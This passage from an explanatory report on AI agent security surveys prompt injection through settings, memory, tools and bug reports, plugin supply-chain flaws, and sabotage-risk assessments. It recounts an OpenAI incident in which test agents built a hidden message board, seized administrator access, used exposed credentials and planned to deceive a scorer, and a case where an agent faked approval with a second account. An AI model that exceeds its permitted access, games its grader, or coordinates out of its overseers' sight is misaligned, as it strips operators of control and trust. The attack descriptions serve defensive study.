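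Anthropic fixed all three reported flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's computer.

In these cases the harmful settings came from an outsider, whereas in Pillar's they came from the agent. The repair also doesn't cover settings that an agent writes after the user has trusted the folder. An editor can treat those new files differently only if it records who wrote them.

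### Memory that outlasts a session

An agent can also leave files that affect its own later work. Many agents keep a memory, a set of notes they save in one session (one continuous run, usually for a single task) and load in another. These notes can preserve a user's preferences, but also a mistake or an attacker's instruction.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, expresses this in a short formula. The material that an agent recalls for session *t* is

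cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where Mₜ₋₁ is the memory as the previous session left it, xₜ is the new task, and ρ is whatever method the agent uses to find relevant notes. In the benchmark, the attacker controls the content that one tool returns in one session. The attacker can't change the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. If the agent saves the attacker's text, however, the text becomes part of M and can return in session after session.

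This weakens Biba's low-water mark policy, in which a program regains its original integrity level by restarting. A restarted agent shouldn't regain that level if it reloads notes based on untrustworthy material. To prevent this, the notes would have to keep the low integrity level of their source.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document, web page or code project could plant a false memory about a user in an AI assistant. Assistants running on GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, and those running on Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. These rates cover only storage. A stored memory can cause harm only if the assistant later retrieves it and acts on it, and the study examined those stages separately.

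Defences against prompt injection only partly solve the problem, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a review of such attacks. One likely reason is that a filter on incoming web pages doesn't check the same text when it returns in a later session as the agent's own note.

Text can gain authority when an agent saves it. Developers train models to give some parts of their input priority over others, with the agent maker's instructions near the top and tool results near the bottom. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined how 12 widely used agents assemble this input. It confirmed 282 separate sources, an average of 23.5 per agent, including memory files, settings, folder names and descriptions of add-on tools. Of these, 183 entered at the highest priority level. A sentence from a web page arrives with low priority, but if the agent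 copies it into one of these high-priority sources, it can return with the same priority as the maker's instructions. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the text has gained priority without passing a certified check.

Most of these sources also outlast the session. Li and colleagues found that 181 applied to every session in a particular project, 74 applied to everything the user did with the agent, and 27 disappeared when the session ended.

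To test whether an instruction could move between sources, the researchers planted a harmless one in a lower-ranked or shorter-lived source. They then removed the original, restarted the agent with an unrelated task and checked whether the instruction had survived. They tried 1,761 routes between sources. With GPT-5.5, the agent loaded the instruction again on about 75% of them and obeyed it on about 59%. Some routes raised the instruction's priority but not its lifespan, so these figures don't measure persistence alone. The test also assumed that the attacker already controlled the first source.

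Memory leads to indirect influence only when the later session has more authority than the earlier one, such as when the user has opened a different project that contains passwords or has let the agent send email.

Lee and colleagues found that two agents' memory was safe from an attacker with access to the workspace because it was stored elsewhere. But all eight agents in the study kept their standing instructions in the workspace, and seven loaded them without notifying the user. Storing memory elsewhere also doesn't help if the agent can be persuaded to save something false, so Anthropic expects that agents will increasingly need to check saved material at the start of each session.

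OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings of Li and colleagues, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risk. Ten of the 12 agents could still change their own configuration files when running without step-by-step approval, while Claude Code and Aider asked the user first. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a "context manifest" that lists every source an agent loads, its priority and how long it lasts, because users can't check a file they don't know their agent reads.

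## How can an agent's tools and approved connections be turned to harm?

A tool call takes effect immediately because the software around the agent carries it out, whereas a file affects systems outside the sandbox only when another program opens it. To carry out the call, the software uses a password or other credential that the agent may never see. Anyone who can influence which calls the agent proposes can therefore use that credential without stealing it.

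### What happens in a tool call

A hypothetical charity has an agent with three tools, which search the office mailbox, look up donors' records, and send email. A donor writes to ask how much she gave last year, and a staff member asks the agent to reply.

This agent works in the same loop as the agent that put a weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model first proposes a call to the donor records, with the donor's name as an argument, a detail the tool needs. The surrounding software decides whether to carry out the call. If it does, it contacts the database using the charity's credential. Once the total comes back, the model proposes an email to the donor, and the software decides whether to send it.

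*ToolFence* (2026), a design for checking tool calls, distinguishes the calls that the model proposes at each step from the subset that the software carries out. The model controls only the proposals. The software determines which of them run, so a safeguard in that software holds even if someone has tricked the model.

When the software contacts the database, it uses the charity's credential, which gives it access to every donor's record. The database can't distinguish a request prompted by a donor's question from one prompted by a stranger's trick. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

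The model trusts both a tool's description and the results it returns. The tool's supplier writes the description, and Google's *Focus on Agents* warns that a deceptive one can trick an agent into doing something harmful. The results can carry a prompt injection. According to *ToolFence*, an injection can change a call's arguments as well as the choice of tool, so an agent could use the right email tool but write to a thief instead of the donor.

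### The Model Context Protocol

Most agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server offers tools. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, a server can run on the user's computer or on a supplier's. The AI application opens a separate connection to each server, then combines all their tools into one list for the model. The charity's mailbox and donor records might come from unrelated companies, but the model can use both in the same task.

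The Model Context Protocol leaves much of the protection to the products that use it. Its *Tools* (2026) specification requires servers to check their inputs and control access, but only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call and that the application show the user what it is about to send.

Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that these labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and then delete files with it. When the developers discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how an application could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". The specification tells applications to distrust labels from untrusted servers and to assume the worst about unlabeled tools. But the blog reports that most applications treat the user's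 decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it.

The July 2026 version of the protocol, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) team describes as the largest revision since launch, doesn't keep track of sessions. If a shop's server needs to remember a basket between calls, it gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. The specification warns that this identifier is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check each time that the caller may use that basket. A server that skipped the check would have the same flaw as the gym booking system that let one customer cancel another's place. If a server has no login, the identifier does work as a capability, and anyone who learns it can use the basket. The specification therefore recommends making such identifiers hard to guess and having them expire.

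These checks become harder to keep track of as more organisations take part. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a simple arrangement between a user and an application, and its authorisations may cross several systems and organisations.

### Right address, wrong account

In a demonstration, the security company PromptArmor stole files from Claude Cowork. Its report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, and Willison (2026) summarised it on 14 January under the same title. PromptArmor gave the agent a folder of confidential property files, along with a document containing hidden instructions. The agent uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service, and the product never asked the user to approve anything.

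PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injection better, sent out customer records by the same route. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Cowork's network filter approved the upload because it checked only the address. Every customer of Anthropic's service uses the same address, and the credential in the request determines whose account receives the data. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's credential, so the file went to the attacker's account.

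Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address makes every function there available. In this case, its approval had allowed uploads to any customer's account. A company that lets its agent read a document-sharing site may also have let it publish there. Shared package services pose the same problem, because they can often do more than deliver packages.

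Anthropic put a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing requests, inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy checks requests for the session's own credential and blocks those that would make Anthropic's service fetch material from elsewhere. The credential check had to be inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where it's possible to determine who or what created a request. Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers'.

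Anthropic could make this repair fairly easily because it runs both the sandbox and the service. An operator that approves another company's service may be unable to tell accounts apart, so it might have to block uploads or give the agent a tool that performs only the one function it needs.

### Harmful tools, harmful content and tools that change

Some tools are written to do harm. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, roughly one in 600. Inspecting a tool's code before installation can catch this, but written instructions can be harmful without containing any code.

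A tool that works as intended can also return harmful content. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to a code-hosting site. The connector passes every malware check, but it loads a project's introductory page, where a stranger has hidden instructions. The MCP blog describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in a calendar event. The calendar tool correctly delivered the event, and the agent had another tool that could run code on the user's computer. Inspecting the calendar tool would not have prevented the attack, because nothing was wrong with the tool.

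Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this is slower and imperfect. Once a poisoned result has led the agent to send data out, the company says, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

A remote tool can pass inspection and become harmful later. Users can keep a fixed copy of a tool on their own computers, but the supplier of a remote tool, or anyone who takes over the supplier's systems, can change it at any time. MCP lets a server notify applications when its list of tools changes, but a tool can keep its name and description while doing something different. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory and advises testing others with fake data first. Such a test could reveal that a tool is already harmful, but it can't detect changes made later.

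### A reviewed version that nobody verified

A fixed local copy is safe only if the installer checks that it has received the right one. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not make this check.

The flaw involved plugins, add-ons that run with all of the user's permissions. To keep plugins safe, a marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its fingerprint, a string of characters that identifies that exact version. The agents requested the version with the recorded fingerprint but never checked that the code they installed matched it. Anyone who controlled the repository where the plugin's code was stored could supply different code without the user clicking on anything, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

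Trent reports that AIR built working demonstrations in May and notified the vendors in June. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so an attacker could also replace a harmless plugin that someone had already installed.

The fix is to compare the installed code with the fingerprint and stop if they differ. On 21 September, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

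AIR argues that no marketplace could have fully solved the problem, because the agent itself fetches the code. This extends Clark and Wilson's point about checks. A review makes one particular piece of code more trusted, but an installer that checks only the label gives the same trust to any code with that label.

AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins, and says the flaw affected neither. Its claim that this was the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem" is hard to reconcile with its earlier report that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Those figures come from AIR alone, but they suggest that losing control of a repository is a realistic danger. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaw was real.

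### What penetration tests found

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests they carried out at IBM Research in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, so the team tested two proprietary products to find out whether stricter development and review made them safer. Both products had weaknesses similar to those in the open-source agents.

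One product was an assistant that read bug reports, located the faulty code and proposed a fix. The testers had access to the assistant's code and attacked an isolated copy. They considered one attacker who could only read a project and submit bug reports, and another who could also change the project's code.

Attackers needed only to submit reports to cause harm. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a false one could distort the proposed fix. The assistant examined a report only when a project owner asked it to, but attackers could hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read but the owner would not see on screen. If the owner accepted the fix, the attacker would have changed the project through someone authorized to change it.

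Attackers could also take over the computer that ran the assistant, because the assistant's allowlist included commands that can start other programs. Pillar found a similar weakness in Codex. The computer was poorly isolated and could reach stored copies of other projects. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The developers told the testers that users who asked for help, as the owner had, were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

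The other product let customers build their own chatbots from ready-made tools, and the testers acted as an ordinary customer. Two of the tools could run any code on the company's computers. When the testers used one tool to ask for code that would give them control of the machine, the model recognised that the code might be unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The other tool had a test page that ran code without involving the model, so better safety training would not have prevented this. Data from earlier sessions also remained on the machine, where another customer might find it.

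Most of these failures were in the isolation, so they were not cases of indirect influence. The exception is the distorted fix, which needed only a false bug report and a trusting owner. Eykholt and colleagues recommend stronger sandboxes and narrower network access, which would limit a takeover. A sandbox would not stop an owner from accepting a bad fix, so their advice to check the agent's inputs and outputs is more relevant to that case.

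The same researchers reviewed OpenClaw's code in February 2026 and found more defences than in either product, including allowlists and containers. But its rules applied at four levels, which made them hard to understand and easy to misconfigure. The main session also ran outside any sandbox by default, with the user's permissions.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a broader but less structured test. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had memory and could communicate with other people, and identified at least ten significant security breaches. Neither study measured how often attacks succeed. Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products, and *Agents of Chaos* describes a search for failures in early prototypes.

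Success rates matter more for agents than for ordinary software, because the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that testers should check not only for stolen credentials and broken tools, but also whether an attacker can make the system act against its purpose. Even a moderate success rate can be a serious risk if the consequences are severe.

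### Permitted calls, harmful sequence

Suppose a stranger emails the charity with hidden instructions to send out its donor list. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the donor records and sends an email. The charity has approved all three tools, so a check that considers each call separately finds nothing wrong. If *a* is the rule for single calls and *A* is the charity's policy for the whole task, then

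a(c₁) ∧ a(c₂) ∧ a(c₃) does not imply A(c₁, c₂, c₃)

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) calls this a compositional authorization failure, in which steps that are each permitted together break a wider policy.

Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The charity's agent has all three. The MCP blog points out that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several suppliers, who may not know that the others' tools are present.

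Attackers can exploit this. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites an experiment in which each prompt scored below 2% for harmfulness, but the complete sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. The strongest defence reduced the success rate by only 28.8%.

One remedy is to track what the agent has read. Once it has opened both a stranger's email and a private record, the software could require a person to approve anything the agent sends out. But the charity's agent does nothing except read emails, look up donors and reply, so staff would have to approve nearly every message. They might soon give these approvals as little attention as Claude Code's users gave its permission requests.

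A more precise rule would also depend on the tool call's arguments. The charity could let the agent send a donor's total only to the address in that donor's record. The reply to the donor would go out without delay, and the software would block the stranger's request.

Even a check on the whole sequence can miss a violation of a policy that covers several tasks. Suppose the charity promises that donors' health will never affect which letter they receive. The agent sends a gentle letter to a donor who is ill and a pushy one to a healthy donor whose record is otherwise identical. Staff would approve either letter on its own, and only a comparison of the two shows that the agent broke the promise.

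*Local Allow, Global Deny* proves that a monitor that checks one task at a time cannot detect this kind of violation without also raising false alarms. Each task follows the rules on its own, so a monitor that never flags a compliant task must let both through. To enforce its promise, the charity would have to compare what the agent did for different donors.

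## What happens when agents feed build and release pipelines?

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that test, package and release software. The company that runs it permits every step, but the later steps have far more authority than the earlier ones. An agent that can only suggest a change at the start may therefore affect software on many thousands of devices.

### From proposed change to released software

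Suppose a small company makes an app that shows bus times. Its agent fixes bugs in a sandbox and can do nothing with a finished fix except propose it. The fix then goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who or what checks the fix | Authority at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits the fix | The agent itself | Suggesting changes |
| Testing | The pipeline builds the app with the fix and runs it | Automated tests | Running code on the company's machines, often with passwords for test services |
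| Review | A programmer reads the fix | The programmer | Accepting changes into the official code |
| Packaging | The pipeline turns the official code into an installable app and signs it | A rule that the earlier stages succeeded | Using the company's signing key |
| Release | The pipeline sends the app to the app store | A manager, or another automatic rule | Publishing in the company's name |
| Installation | Customers' phones install the update | The phone, which checks the signature | Running on customers' phones |

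The programmer is the only person certain to read the fix. The signature proves that the company packaged the app and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the fix is harmless. Every later stage therefore depends on the programmer's review.

Testing usually comes before review, so that the programmer doesn't waste time reading a fix that doesn't work. This means the company's machines run the fix before any person has read it. If the test machine holds valuable passwords, harmful code in the fix could use them before the reviewer sees it.

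The pipeline's instructions are another weak point, because programmers often keep them in the same project as the code. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) warns that an agent's returned work can change files nobody has reviewed, including the instructions the pipeline will follow next time. Ghosh's sandbox returns the agent's work as a list of changes and requires a separate decision on each file before writing any of them. Sensitive files need explicit consent. The sandbox also keeps a signed record of these decisions, although Ghosh notes that an intact record doesn't prove the work was correct.

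### How a pipeline amplifies privilege

Goel calls pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms because a participant with few rights supplies work that a stage with many rights carries out. The bus company's agent only has permission to make suggestions, but its authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, extends to every customer's phone.

An agent that can start the pipeline has even more influence. In Goel's example, the agent writes the script that an automated workflow runs, and it can read the workflow's log, including any password printed there. The agent may also be able to bypass the approval that normally comes before a release by starting several workflows in a row.

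Pipelines are easier to monitor than personal computers. Cohen and colleagues note that a build step using an agent's output runs where the operator can log it, whereas the same hand-off on a programmer's computer is invisible by default.

Goel sorts the risks of agents in such privileged environments into six overlapping categories. Ambient authority, prompt injection and harmful chains of permitted steps are three of them. The others are:

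- **Capability–intent mismatch:** the agent has tools that its job doesn't require.
- **Indirect secret exposure:** passwords leak through logs, error messages or other side effects.
- **State persistence and propagation:** the agent's changes to files or settings affect later work.

Goel's experiment tested four of the six categories, leaving out indirect exposure and persistence. Goel ran each scenario ten times without protection and ten times with one protective measure, for 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent did anything beyond the scope of its task.

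In the scenario about chained steps, scripts that ran in a pipeline sent out secrets in all ten unprotected runs. With a policy check, none did, and the agent still completed its task every time. The check also shortened the running time by about three and a half minutes because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. A filter for planted instructions did much worse, reducing unsafe runs only from nine to five and adding about 54 minutes.

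Goel acknowledges that real pipelines often need wider authority than this small experiment allowed. Ten clean runs also prove little about reliability, because a measure that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten clean runs.

### Strangers' text inside the pipeline

An agent can also work inside a pipeline. Google used its coding agent, Gemini CLI, to sort bug reports for Gemini CLI's own public project. Anyone could file a report, and the agent read it on a machine that held some of the project's credentials. A stranger who files a report is in the same position as Tymshare's user, with the agent as the confused deputy.

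*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reported in May that a stranger could have used a bug report to take over a Google project's code, and so the software that its users install. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The project's pipeline depended for its safety on a list of the tools its AI agent could use, but Gemini CLI, which ran the agent, ignored that list in the automatic mode the pipeline used. Google made the list apply in that mode and stopped leaving a credential that gave access to the code on the pipeline's machine.

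The repair was incomplete. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, described in August how three further assumptions had failed:

- **The list now restricted the agent.** Gemini CLI had changed the form in which it accepted such lists. Google's pipeline still used the old form, so the program silently ignored it.
- **Nobody could reach the cloud credential on the pipeline's machine.** This was a reasonable assumption until an agent that might obey strangers began running commands there.
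- **The account behind the credential had few powers.** Google's official setup script had in fact allowed it to act as other accounts in the same cloud project.

As a result, a person with no access could have gained editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project. Google said this project existed only to host the bug-sorting system, which limited the possible damage. But other organisations could have used the same script to connect the agent to more valuable projects.

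Pillar reported the problem on 11 June, and Google had introduced the main fixes by 17 June. Google tightened the limits on tools, hid the credential from the agent and narrowed the account's permission. Organisations that ran the old script would still need to check for the extra permission, because correcting the script doesn't change existing accounts.

Lisichkin demonstrated the attack on a copy of the pipeline, after relaxing the agent's instructions so that it would reliably attempt the harmful action. The demonstration shows that the protections around the agent would have failed, but not how often a stranger could have persuaded the original agent to attempt that action. The ignored list is the most instructive part of the case because it looked to an operator exactly like one that worked. A program should not start if it finds a security setting it doesn't recognise.

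### Sabotage without an outside attacker

An agent could also feed harmful work into a pipeline without an outsider telling it to. Anthropic's risk reports consider this danger because Claude writes much of the code and data that the company uses to build later models. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes eight pathways to serious harm. The *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers the six of these that concern the model's use inside the company.

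Four of the pathways run through Anthropic's own research and software. For each one, the reports list reasons for thinking that harm is unlikely and grade how much reassurance each reason provides:

| Pathway | Harmful acts required | "The model is unlikely to try" | "Checks would catch or prevent it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong in February, moderate in April | Weak in both |
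| Sabotage of a few important experiments or systems | Few, complex | Moderate in both | Moderate in both |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | Few, complex | Moderate in both | Moderate in both |
| Altered training data for later models | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong in February, moderate in April | Moderate in February, weak in April |

Persistently poor work includes buggy code, false data and unpromising experiments. Each lapse could look like an honest mistake, and a model might not need to write out any reasoning that would show otherwise, so Anthropic gives monitoring little weight here. It relies more on the argument that occasional poor work would do little damage and that researchers would probably notice if it were frequent.

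Anthropic estimates that such sabotage would be unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long or to lead researchers to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about a project. The estimate covers only projects that are at least one employee's main priority, so it gives less assurance about work that nobody watches closely.

A model could distort research with a few acts only if it found an important experiment that nobody was likely to check. Anthropic says it tries not to rely on any single result. It also argues that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, since one discovery would lead staff to search for the rest.

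Simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. If reviewers independently catch each attempt with probability *p*, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 10%, reviewers have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts, but only a 19% chance of catching at least one of two. The argument is therefore weaker for pathways that require few acts, where Anthropic has to rely more on the difficulty of each act. The argument also assumes that reviewers recognise sabotage when they find it, since a programmer who fixes it as an ordinary bug won't search for more.

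Anthropic is further reassured about hidden weaknesses in code because its staff review security-related code much more consistently than early research code, and because ordinary defences such as limits on network traffic still work if a weakness gets through. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview did add a weakness, it would most likely do so to get around an obstacle in some other task.

When an agent writes or edits training data, the pipeline produces a new model, and the hand-off happens when training begins. Anthropic automatically filters much of this data, but not all of it, and people check samples. In February, Anthropic judged that these checks gave moderate reassurance. In the April report, it lowered this to weak, noting among other things that data for training automated monitors usually gets less stringent filtering. It also gave less weight to experience with earlier models,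 because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than previous releases.

Some evidence suggests that models can behave in these ways. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled data to influence later outcomes. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. By August, Anthropic had raised its overall rating of the risk from very low to low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, still described catastrophic harm from persistently poor safety research as "likely to be mitigated".

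In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic would probably catch deliberate poor work over time, but he is less confident that it would catch poor work caused by a lack of motivation. He also doubts that the company would notice everything its monitoring is supposed to catch, since it discovered the three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

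His broader objection is that Anthropic leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. The February report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April report excluded them. Excluding them makes the analysis more manageable by focusing it on what a model might try to do. But for a build pipeline, this leaves out a large part of the problem, because a careless flaw passes through the same stages as a deliberate one and reaches the same customers.

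Anthropic is also evaluating its own models and safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of the February report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's review of the August report as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

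### What tests and reviewers catch

Tests are good at detecting failures that somebody has anticipated. If the agent's fix makes the bus app show the wrong timetable, a test that compares the display with a known timetable will catch the mistake, however many fixes the agent submits. But tests won't reveal that the fix also sends customers' locations to a stranger unless someone thought to check what the app sends.

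A human reviewer can notice problems that no test was written to catch. For example, a programmer might ask why a correction to a bus timetable also changes how the company signs its app. Reviewers have more trouble when the change looks reasonable, like the fixes based on false bug reports in IBM Research's penetration test. Research results are even harder to review, and Anthropic expects its monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code.

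Reviewing also takes time, and agents have increased the amount of code to review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Anthropic said in its August report that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

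A programmer who has three hours a day to review 12 changes can spend 15 minutes on each. If an agent raises the number to 36, that falls to five minutes. The company can then hire more reviewers, delay releases or accept less careful reviews, which add no expense or delay until something goes wrong.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as changes multiply, as Claude Code's users did when they faced many permission requests. The comparison is loose, because approving a single action is quicker and simpler than reviewing code. But Goel also warns that human approval, which he rates highly for sensitive operations, is vulnerable to fatigue.

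Anthropic's reassurance depends partly on human reviewers, whose attention is scarce. In April, Anthropic wrote that it didn't trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review and other checks. It expected this safeguard to weaken as models became more reliable and people had less reason to check them. Automated reviewers can do some of the work, but a company that uses them is again relying on software to check other software.

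A company can make better use of its reviewers by having them pay more attention to changes that could reach more authority. One altered line in the pipeline's instructions may deserve more time than a thousand lines that only affect the app's colours. The bus company could require a person to approve any change to its signing, release or test instructions, and keep the passwords for those stages away from the machines that run unreviewed code.

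The company must also make sure the reviewer is independent of the agent. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and used a second account to make the change look approved. Requiring two accounts separates duties only if different people control them.

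## What happened when OpenAI's agents misused a shared package service?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given these agents no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through a service meant only for fetching software. Agents had already been using that service for weeks to leave one another messages.

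Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers April to late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the week of the attack from the agents' messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another independent research organisation.

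### A service with more access than its users

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

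Each agent worked in its own sandbox and sometimes needed extra software. OpenAI didn't want the sandboxes to contact public package sites, so it ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a service that fetched packages from outside and stored them. This made the service a trusted component with an internet connection that the agents lacked.

Many sandboxes used the same credential for this service. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service also isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart. An agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could create entries that other agents could see. The service therefore gave agents in separate sandboxes a storage channel, in Lampson's sense.

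### Notes in the package service

The earliest agent-written file that OpenAI knows of on the package service dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open. It tried to make the service fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file behind.

Four days later, another agent was missing a file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own requests and replies.

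The agents didn't need to exploit any flaw to do this, because OpenAI had issued the credentials and the service accepted the files. OpenAI had expected agents to use the service only for software, but nothing enforced this.

By 26 May, information from the message board had helped agents find a flaw that let them contact outside websites through the service. On the same day, agents in an unrelated project with limited web access found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. They used these to set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

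Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. This was the first missed chance to intervene. OpenAI's report describes no response, and the agents kept using the service.

### An alert, an outage and a partial repair

On 26 June, agents exploited a different flaw in the package service to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Over the next eight days, they created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands inside the service.

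A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and discovered that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.

The misuse continued until the agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and the agents' add-ons, and concluded that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

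OpenAI brought a fresh copy online on 6 July. Its engineers stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential, blocked the functions with the known flaw and restricted the requests that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent again reached a public website. By that afternoon, agents could again leave messages for others to read, this time in folder names. The repair had closed the route to administrator control, but agents could still write where other agents could read.

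According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point or understand its importance. Responders had identified it eight days before they discovered the takeover.

### From one request to 1,200 agents

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in its new experiments. One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had a task that was impossible to complete in the required way. According to Wijk and colleagues, it spent about seven hours testing what it could create in the package service, noticed other agents using the same service, and posted a request for ideas at about 23:00 on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

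By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The message and file total combines about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files with an allowance for entries that the researchers couldn't classify. The count of 700 comes from a model that searched the agents' records for signs of participation. It includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials, and some that may have taken part only briefly.

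Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they started several large projects to deceive it. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by just submitting the answers.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (July 2026) described the attack as a plan to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.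 OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Agents also used the board to give each other instructions. An agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a larger budget took over its notes and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents announced which jobs they had taken, asked others to wait, and sometimes vetoed a plan.

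However, anyone could write under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posed as another, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages. At least 19 published keys for signing, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

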